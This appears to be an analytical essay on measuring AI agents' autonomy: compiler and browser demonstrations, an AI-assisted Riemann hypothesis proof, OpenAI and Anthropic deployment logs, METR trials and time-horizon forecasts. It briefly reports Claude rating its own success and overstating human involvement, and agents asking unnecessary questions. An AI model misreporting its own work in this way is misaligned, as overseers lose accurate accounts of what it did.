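Carlini put most of the effort into the agents' surroundings, especially the tests, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. Carlini found good test suites, wrote scripts to build existing software with the new compiler, and added tests after seeing what the agents got wrong. The agents had no internet access, but they could compare their compiler with GCC, a widely used free compiler.

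Few jobs come with as much help as writing a compiler. A team designing a new product has no finished version to compare it with, and often no agreement on what it should do. Browsers are closer to compilers because they have conformance suites, which test whether a browser follows web standards. The developer Simon Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and called these suites "the cheat code", as quoted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026).

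Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem is an even clearer case. The proof already existed, and Lean checks every step. A person must confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one, but after that the agent can't pass with a wrong answer. These projects are therefore strong evidence about work that a program can check, and much weaker evidence about work that needs human judgement.

### What did people do during the run?

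Carlini intervened several times during the two weeks, in the usual sense of the word, despite describing agent teams as working "without active human intervention". Each agent chose its own next problem, and no one corrected the agents' code line by line. But Carlini noticed what was going wrong and redirected the work by changing the tests. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

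"Minimal oversight", used of the 30-hour run, and "limited human guidance", used of the 11-day run, could each describe one message or 50. A log of every message and every change to the tests would show how much people intervened. The content of the messages matters as well as their number, since one hint about the right approach may save an agent days of work.

### Does the work split into independent parts?

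No agent had to stay on track for two weeks in the two-week run by 16 agents. Even if all 16 ran around the clock, they worked for 5,376 hours in total, an average of less than three hours for each of the nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session started afresh, with only the code and written notes to show what earlier sessions had done.

At first the work was easy to divide because the tests produced many separate failures and each agent could pick one. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was much harder to divide. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini, rather than the agents, took the crucial step of finding a way to divide the job. He compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault was in that selection, and different selections gave the agents different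 bugs to fix.

Cursor left more of the division of work to its agents. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. But people designed this arrangement. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* explains that models failed "in predictable ways" on long tasks, and that the company built a custom scaffold to address these failures.

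### What did it cost?

Building the compiler took 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, for just under $20,000. Carlini considers this a fraction of what it would have cost him to write it himself. The figure covers only model use, so a fair comparison would add the cost of the time Carlini spent on tests.

Willison reports that Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens, which is hard to convert into money because token prices vary. Fable 5.2 currently costs $8 per million input tokens, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists only $0.20 per million for rereading text that the system has stored. A trillion tokens would cost $8 million at the first price and $200,000 at the second. Cursor used other models, but any token count without a bill has the same problem.

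A high cost limits what a demonstration implies for other users, who may not be able to afford hundreds of agents or a long series of failures, but it doesn't make the demonstration false.

### Does anyone use the result?

Carlini's compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, as well as several databases and the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But Carlini says it cannot yet replace an ordinary compiler. It fails on some projects, and even at its best it produces less efficient code than GCC with all optimizations switched off. It also uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, with limited success.

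According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. He concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation. The browser had more visible faults. It displayed Google's homepage mostly correctly, but with a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon near the search button.

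Work that a company needs for itself is a better test, because the company suffers if the result is bad. Cursor's agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own product to a different interface framework, adding 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. If Cursor's engineers adopt and maintain that code, the migration will be better evidence than the browser.

*Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model cut the time needed to get the company's software running on an AMD chip from up to 12 months to about three days. The three days covered prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input, for one model. "Up to 12 months" is the top of a range, and the comparison is fair only if those months covered the same work.

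### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude and that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified it. The proof is correct regardless of how much it cost or how many attempts failed. It is also far beyond any time horizon METR has measured, since mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

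It is much less clear how autonomous Claude was. Alpöge says the work started from two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. Alpöge then guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem, after which, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude contributed mathematical ideas as well as routine checking. For example, it suggested how many times to repeat a key construction, a choice that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. But Alpöge had chosen the direction, which few users could have done. Anthropic could test how much this mattered by giving fresh copies of the model the mathematics available beforehand, with no guidance, and counting how many find a proof.

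An earlier run, in August, is better evidence of autonomy, although its result was much smaller. Claude was originally asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas that didn't work and directed 60 subagents to vet its approaches. According to Scientific American, people did little more than encourage it, with messages such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result about the zeta function, which is central to the problem. Anthropic describes this result as an unintended by-product. Alpöge and another of the company's mathematicians then checked the work.

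Telling an agent to "keep going" gives it no mathematical help, but it may matter if the agent would otherwise give up, as OpenAI's o1 often did. This kind of help is easy to automate, and Carlini's restarting script does something similar. Choosing a promising approach to a famous problem is much harder to automate.

The two runs are not a controlled test of how much guidance helps, because Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, which was not available in August.

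The proof also shows how poorly the length of an output measures the work behind it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that the proof filled more than 250,000 pages. The first version had 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later a version with 76,000 lines appeared, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both. A million lines of browser code, or 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, may likewise be far more than necessary.

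### Why demonstrations are still useful

Demonstrations can reveal abilities that a saturated test misses, without anyone having to time people on projects that take months. Carlini's compiler series showed a clear difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without any human times. The two Fermat runs may also show rapid progress, since the second took 30 hours, about a ninth of the first run's 11 days. That comparison depends on whether the second run used similar computing power and whether it could draw on the first run's code.

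A success is also more convincing if people named the goal in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that earlier AI proofs could have been of problems that happened to be easy for AI. This objection is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything that "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. The proof does show that current AI can contribute original ideas to a major mathematical problem, but it can't establish Yudkowsky's broader prediction on its own.

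For some purposes, one success is all that matters. Mathematicians, for example, need to prove a theorem only once.

Carlini's stated aim was to find out what models can "just barely achieve" now, to prepare for what they will do reliably later. METR's curve allows a rough estimate of the time between the two. Suppose an agent completes a project once in 20 attempts, and its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did. To reach a 50% success rate, horizons would have to double about 5.2 times, which would take about 19 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Reaching 80% would take about 28 months. These figures assume that the project behaves like METR's tasks and that the trend continues. The wait would be shorter if the agent's current success rate were higher than one in 20, but a single demonstration can't establish that rate.

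## How agents perform in actual use

Companies that use their own agents can count the failures that demonstrations leave out. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without human intervention 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them. A month later, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Both figures can be right because OpenAI's describes deployed autonomy, which also depends on which tasks people give agents and how much freedom they allow them.

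### What company logs can measure

A log typically contains the request, the agent's actions and any messages people sent while it worked. Companies have used logs to produce four kinds of figure.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success without intervention | The share of tasks that agents complete with no help | It depends on which tasks people hand over and on who judges the result |
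| Intervention rate | Corrections, hints and redirections per task or session | It falls when people stop watching, as well as when agents improve |
| Run length | Time by the clock from start to stop | A slow agent has longer runs than a fast one doing the same work |
| Task mix | The kinds and lengths of work that people request | A request counts even if the agent fails |

Journalists have misread some of these figures. Fortune (2026) described tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but OpenAI's figure was the time a person would need. The summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presented a 25% rate of success without intervention as a 75% failure rate, although agents may have finished some of the remaining tasks with a little help.

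Data on the tasks people give agents doesn't measure how well agents can do them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May, 70.2% of users had requested a task that would take a person more than an hour. People are clearly trying longer tasks, but both figures count a user who made one such request the same as a user who made many, and neither depends on whether the agent succeeded.

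### OpenAI's agents at work on OpenAI's research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. That is almost 25 hours of running time per human workday, which is possible because many agents ran at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, or nearly 46 hours.

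Agents' running time includes waiting and failed steps, and three agents trying the same problem add three times as much running time as one, so the total doesn't mean that each researcher now has the equivalent of five or six extra colleagues. Spending has similar problems as a measure. The median researcher's daily use rose from over $600 in August to $2,400 in October at list prices, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the increase can partly reflect a switch to more expensive models.

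OpenAI measured success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, which is also an estimate. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

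OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Suppose people hand over 100 tasks and the classifier can determine the outcome of 60, of which 42 succeeded. The reported success rate would be 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, depending on the other 40. It is probably nearer the lower end, because agents tend to be good at work that is easy to judge. OpenAI's charts also omit points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which avoids noisy estimates but may hide rare kinds of work.

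In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with separate figures for success without intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents may succeed much more often than this when people help. If half of the successes on longer tasks still involved an intervention in October, the total success rate on those tasks would be 70%. That figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

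Success rates varied widely by type of task. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing serving code, which runs finished models and makes them available to users. A company could therefore raise its average success rate by giving agents more monitoring tasks, even if they got no better at either type. If 39% of its tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing serving code, the average would be 46%. With 60% monitoring, it would be 57%.

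Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where monitoring was one of the categories in which researchers' use of agents grew notably between January and August. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not reflect only improvement in the agents. The rise could also understate that improvement if researchers have learned to trust agents with harder work of the same length. OpenAI could correct for part of this effect by publishing success rates for each kind of task and applying October's rates to March's mix of tasks.

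The 46% figure covers only delegated tasks and can't be read as a share of all research, because researchers also keep some work for themselves. High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output in the September report. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers all of this work, including what people kept for themselves, and weights each task by the time a person would spend on it. But "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%.

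### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam's case against the benchmark charts rests on these internal data. Using benchmark scores, Naam estimated that the best model on September 1, 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Google's figure comes from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

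Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. At 80% success, the gap between OpenAI's internal horizon and the forecasts also widened from June to October. Naam concludes that forecasters did their best without real-world data, but should now change their estimates.

OpenAI's published success rates provide a rough check on the 12 minutes. Treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints), and draw a logistic line like METR's through October's rates:

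1. At 46%, the natural logarithm of the odds of success is −0.16. At 35%, it is −0.62. The log-odds therefore fall by 0.46 when task length doubles.
2. To reach 50%, the log-odds must rise by 0.16, which takes about a third of a doubling. The 50% horizon is 2 hours 13 minutes.
3. To reach 80%, they must rise by 1.55, which takes about 3.4 doublings. The 80% horizon is 16 minutes.

Naam's 12 minutes is therefore plausible, but an 80% horizon estimated from these data is sensitive to small changes in the measured success rates. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. The 50% horizon would have changed by only five minutes, because 50% is much closer to the success rates that OpenAI measured.

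The same line gives about 17% success without intervention on tasks that would take a person three working days. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail five out of six such tasks when left alone, because the definition allows for human direction.

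The 26.7-hour figure is much less reliable, because Naam converted it from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than taking it from METR's measurements. ECI is a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. It has no units of human time, so the conversion relies on the past relationship between ECI scores and time horizons.

METR's measurements suggest that the result is too high. In November, METR's highest measured horizon was 27 hours at 50% success, almost the same length as Naam's estimate at 80%. METR's 80% horizons have usually been between a fifth and a tenth of its 50% horizons, so 27 hours at 50% would imply 2.7 to 5.4 hours at 80%. The choice of figures makes a large difference to the gap with OpenAI's data:

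| Benchmark side of the comparison | Benchmark horizon | OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's estimate for the best model, 80% | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| Naam's estimate for the matching model, 80% | about 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33 |
| Estimate from METR's latest 50% horizon, 80% | 2.7 to 5.4 hours | 12 minutes | 14 to 27 |
| METR's data for Claude Opus 4.6, 80% | about 70 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 |
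| METR's latest measurement, 50% | 27 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes | 12 |

The ratio for Opus 4.6 understates the gap between benchmarks and actual use, since the model dates from February and OpenAI's researchers had newer ones by the autumn. The comparison at 50% is probably the fairest, because it uses METR's own measurement and needs little extrapolation from OpenAI's rates, and the twelvefold gap it shows is still large.

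The whole gap could come from a difference in whose time is counted. METR uses newcomers' times. OpenAI says only that its times are how long a human would take, and its classifier may well have estimated times for OpenAI's own researchers. If the ratio between newcomers' and maintainers' times on METR's own software issues applies here, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours, a range that includes OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. That ratio is too rough to prove that the difference explains the whole gap, but until OpenAI says whose time it estimates, we can't tell how much of the gap reflects worse performance on real work.

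Impossible tasks also shorten an agent's time horizon, especially the 80% horizon. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist, or forget to give it access to a file. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, the 80% horizon shrinks by more than four-fifths and the 50% horizon by about a third. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. A skilled person would also fail at these tasks, so failing them is weak evidence about an agent's ability, but the user still ends up without a result.

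Naam has added replies to three objections: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some tasks are impossible. The best answer to the objection about Anthropic is the comparison of OpenAI's and Google's internal results with estimates for the corresponding models, which still shows gaps of 33-fold and 41-fold. However, these ratios depend on the ECI conversion. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

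The widening of the gap also depends on the success rate. Fitting the same kind of line to March's figures gives the following growth:

| OpenAI's internal horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 5 months |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

Inside OpenAI, agents' 50% time horizon is growing somewhat more slowly than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies, and their 80% horizon is growing very slowly, as Naam found. One possible explanation is that some tasks are impossible, which would hold down the 80% horizon however good the agents become. Another is that agents are learning to do long tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones, which would weaken the case for leaving them unsupervised. OpenAI could test these explanations by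 having researchers attempt a sample of the short tasks that agents failed.

Naam is right that a 27-hour benchmark horizon does not mean OpenAI's agents can reliably do 27-hour jobs for its researchers. But the factor of 133 mostly reflects how Naam estimated the benchmark horizon, so it should not be used to discount METR's figures.

### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long people let an agent work before it stops, which is quite different from a time horizon. It analysed turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. That threshold had nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over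 45 in January 2026, before falling slightly.

METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading Claude model during much of this period. Anthropic warns against comparing that figure, which measures how long tasks take people, directly with 42 minutes of running time. If the agent worked five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn would cover three and a half hours of human work, so the longest turns may have been fairly close to METR's horizon. At that speed, the median turn would cover less than four minutes of human work.

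Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If better models were the only cause, turn lengths should have jumped with each release. This suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. But a jump would look more gradual anyway, because users don't all switch to a new model on the same day and Anthropic's chart shows seven-day averages.

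Short turns are weak evidence that people could safely give agents more freedom, even if this is true. Many people have short jobs to do. Others may have good reason to step in early, since an agent with a 50% chance of success is often not worth leaving alone for hours.

Anthropic's data on its own staff are better evidence because they cover results as well as running times. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff had only become careless, their results would probably not have improved. However, Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded, so the doubling is reliable only if Claude judged its own work fairly.

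Intervention rates are harder to interpret among the general public. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. If interruptions were independent across turns, a ten-turn session would have a 61% chance of at least one interruption with an experienced user and a 40% chance with a new one.

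Anthropic attributes experienced users' higher interruption rate to a change in how they supervise. Beginners approve every action, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Either way, a higher interruption rate does not mean that the agent is less autonomous.

People interrupt agents for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Counting all of these as failures would understate the agent's performance.

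Claude also stops itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), but also to request passwords or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Some of these questions were probably unnecessary. But an agent that asks before deleting a database will have a shorter run than one that goes ahead, and a lower rate of unaided success if the answer counts as an intervention. A company that focused only on increasing run length or unaided success could end up with a worse agent.

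The risks people accept also limit what usage data can show. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, although Claude made these classifications and tended to overstate human involvement. A good record under these conditions is much stronger evidence about software work that people can check and undo than about agents that make payments or handle medical records.

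### METR's trials with software developers

Logs cannot show what would have happened without the agent, so METR ran a randomized trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. This kept the developers from reserving AI for the tasks where they expected it to help.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

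The developers used AI tools from early 2025, when the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. It does show why an agent's time horizon may not translate into time saved. These developers knew their projects so well that they could do many tasks faster than a newcomer could. They also had to write instructions, wait, and check or fix the AI's output.

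The trial is also a reason for caution about surveys, because METR's developers misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even after finishing the work. In OpenAI's November report, the median respondent of 101 would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This shows that researchers value agents highly, and they may well be right about today's much stronger models.

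METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer trial, then under way, to repeat and extend the experiment. By February 2026, METR had concluded that the design no longer worked well, because many developers did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks for which they most wanted to use AI. The early results pointed to a speed-up, but METR did not consider them reliable.

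The missing tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

METR has looked for alternatives that do not require anyone to give up AI. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agent transcripts. In one such study, Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from the organization's technical staff to estimate an upper limit on the time saved. Adding up how long the tasks would have taken by hand tends to exaggerate the benefit, because people also give agents work they would otherwise have skipped.

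### Separating ability from permission

The success rate on delegated tasks can rise simply because people delegate less. Suppose two companies use the same agent and each has 1,000 tasks. The first delegates only 200 tasks that it expects to go well, and the agent completes 180 of them without help. The second delegates all 1,000, and the agent completes 460 without help. The first company's success rate is 90% and the second's is 46%, although the first company's agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. A claim about deployed autonomy therefore needs to include both the success rate and the share of work that people delegated.

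To measure ability separately, the cautious company could draw a random sample from all 1,000 tasks, including those its staff would normally keep. An agent would attempt each task without help, with all the access the task requires, in a copy of the company's systems where mistakes do no harm. Staff would judge the results without knowing whether an agent or a colleague had produced them.

If the agent completed 46% of the sample, the company would know that the agent could do far more than the 18% of all tasks it completes in ordinary use. That would not justify handing over everything, because more than half of the results would be failures that someone had to find. The company would gain most from learning to predict which of the remaining tasks the agent can do.

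## Projecting the trend to a date

People turn time horizons into forecasts by assuming that growth will continue and working out when it will reach a target, such as a month of skilled work. The calculation is short:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

A work-month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the latest horizon of 27 hours. Reaching it takes 2.63 more doublings, the base-2 logarithm of 6.2. That would take about 9.5 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report, or 18 months at the older trend's doubling time of seven months.

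| Target | Human time | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week | 40 hours | 0.57 | 2 months, early 2027 | 4 months, early 2027 |
| Work-month | 167 hours | 2.63 | 9.5 months, autumn 2027 | 18 months, mid-2028 |
| Work-year | 2,000 hours | 6.21 | 22 months, autumn 2028 | 43 months, mid-2030 |

On each date, the best public agent should succeed half the time on tasks of that length, provided the tasks resemble METR's. The formula does not imply that the agent could do a month of an employee's ordinary work.

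Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, use this kind of projection to ask when companies might build software instead of buying it. They fitted a trend to METR's data from 2023 onward and got a doubling time of 129 days. Starting from a time horizon of 27 hours, that trend would reach a work-month in 11 months and a work-year in 26. They call their dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will replace products. Their uncertainty ranges cover how much the dates depend on which models are in the data, but not uncertainty about METR's tasks.

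### How far an error moves the date

If the true horizon is shorter than 27 hours, growth first has to make up the difference, which delays every target by the same number of months.

| Reason the relevant horizon may be shorter | Factor | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the human times are too long | 2.3 | 4 months | 8 months |
| The job needs 80% success instead of 50% | 5.6 | 9 months | 17 months |
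| OpenAI's internal work is harder than test tasks, at 50% success | 12 | 13 months | 25 months |
| Naam's estimate of the gap between tests and workplace, at 80% success | 133 | 25 months | 49 months |

The factor of 2.3 is ErnestScribbler's figure for a systematic error in the human times. The factor of 5.6 is the ratio of 17.4 hours to 3.1 hours, the 50% and 80% horizons of a model released in April 2026. That model has the longest horizon that Malo and colleagues list.

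*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's March 2025 announcement of the measure, presented it as a strength of the method that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date would change by only about two years. At today's faster rate, it would change by one year. The importance of such an error depends on the decision, since two years hardly matters to someone choosing a career but matters a lot to a company deciding how many programmers to hire next spring.

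The delays in the table also assume that performance at work grows as fast as performance on tests, but OpenAI's figures suggest it grows more slowly. The internal 50% horizon estimated from those figures was 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and was doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would reach 167 hours 31 months later, in spring 2029, and closing the 133-fold gap that Naam reports would take 35 months instead of 25.

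The internal 80% horizon estimated from the same figures was about 16 minutes and doubling only every 19 months. At that rate, it would take almost 15 years to reach a work-month. This estimate is too fragile to use as a forecast, because it relies on OpenAI's success rates for just two months, March and October 2026, and impossible tasks may be lowering the 80% horizon. But it shows how much an optimistic date depends on assuming that agents improve as fast at workplace tasks as they do on tests.

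An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the target is, because it affects every doubling on the way. For models released since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days. At those rates, a time horizon of one work-month would be 9 to 14 months away, and a horizon of one work-year would be 22 to 33 months away.

### Which period to extrapolate from

The choice of starting year widens the range further. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times from the same set of measurements:

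| Models released since | Doubling time | From 27 hours to a work-month | From 27 hours to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 17 months | 40 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 11 months | 27 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 8 months | 18 months |

The case for a steady exponential used to be simple. When METR compared curves for models from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which approaches infinity at a particular date. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because growth showed no sign of slowing. With data from only the rising part of a logistic curve, small differences in the measurements lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

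That comparison ended before most of the speed-up. To defend steady growth now, one has to argue that the trend changed once, around 2024, and has kept to the new rate since. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, fits this reasonably well, because it lies between METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted in August 2025 that the faster rate would last. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 up to that point, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to the old rate. Later releases make that explanation less likely. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025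 at roughly 3.5 months and reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Codex 5.2 and then Opus 4.6 had all exceeded expectations.

The published horizons for 2026 probably understate the rate of growth. They rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 27 hours in November, which is 1.2 doublings in nine and a half months, or one every eight months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the first was probably too high. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, the doubling time over the same period is about four months.

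### Why growth might speed up

The main argument for faster growth is that long tasks may need few skills beyond those that medium ones need. A person who can run a project for several months can usually run one for several years, because both need the same planning, record-keeping and ability to notice that an approach is failing. An agent with those skills could go from month-long to year-long tasks without learning much more, so its horizon would increase rapidly.

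Greenblatt accepts this argument but expects the effect to matter late. For people, the skills that are enough for a day or a week of work aren't enough for several months, so the general skills seem to start mattering at a few months. Greenblatt expects AI systems to reach that point later than people do. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave only a 10 to 15% chance that the effect would make doublings twice as fast as expected before agents could do month-long tasks at 80% success. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, put the chance at about 35%.

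Cotra suspects that the change could come much earlier, because work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't split up the debugging of one failing test, since each step depends on the last. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, although the parts keep affecting each other. A month-long project often benefits from a written plan and separate assignments, and nearly every project of several years already consists of smaller ones. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the work and assigning pieces to others.

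Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a long project rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. In the compiler project, for instance, the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel until Carlini found a way to divide the job.

If Cotra is right, part of any speed-up would come from the way METR measures task length. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. Suppose a 2,000-hour project consists of 50 separate 40-hour pieces. A team of 50 could finish it in a week, and an agent that reliably does 40-hour tasks might be able to finish it too. The agent's horizon would then be 50 times longer in one person's hours but almost unchanged in team time.

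AI might also speed up the research that produces better AI, which Lifland and colleagues believe is already happening.

### Why growth might slow down

Much of the speed-up since 2024 probably came from reinforcement learning, and companies can't keep increasing its share of their computing power. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training computation, and the company increases that amount tenfold each year while its total training computation triples. The share is 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. The same growth would push it past 100% in the fourth year, so from then on the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

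The returns may diminish before that. Reinforcement learning improves a model already trained on large amounts of text, and Greenblatt suggested that further reinforcement learning on the same underlying model might help less and less. OpenAI had apparently not built GPT-5 on a much better underlying model, which Greenblatt took as a sign that the initial training on text was also giving weaker returns. Greenblatt also expected growth in computing power to start slowing around 2029.

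Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but doesn't show when its effect will fade. If that effect were already fading, METR's doubling time should have lengthened in 2026, but by November it had not lengthened noticeably.

The next table shows how much these disagreements matter for the two longer targets. The 10% changes are only illustrations.

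| Growth from November 2026 | To a work-month | To a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| The first takes 3.6 months, and each later one 10% less than the one before | 9 months | 17 months |
| The first takes 3.6 months, and each later one 10% more than the one before | 10 months | 29 months |
| Each takes 3.6 months for a year, then 7 months | 9.5 months | 32 months |

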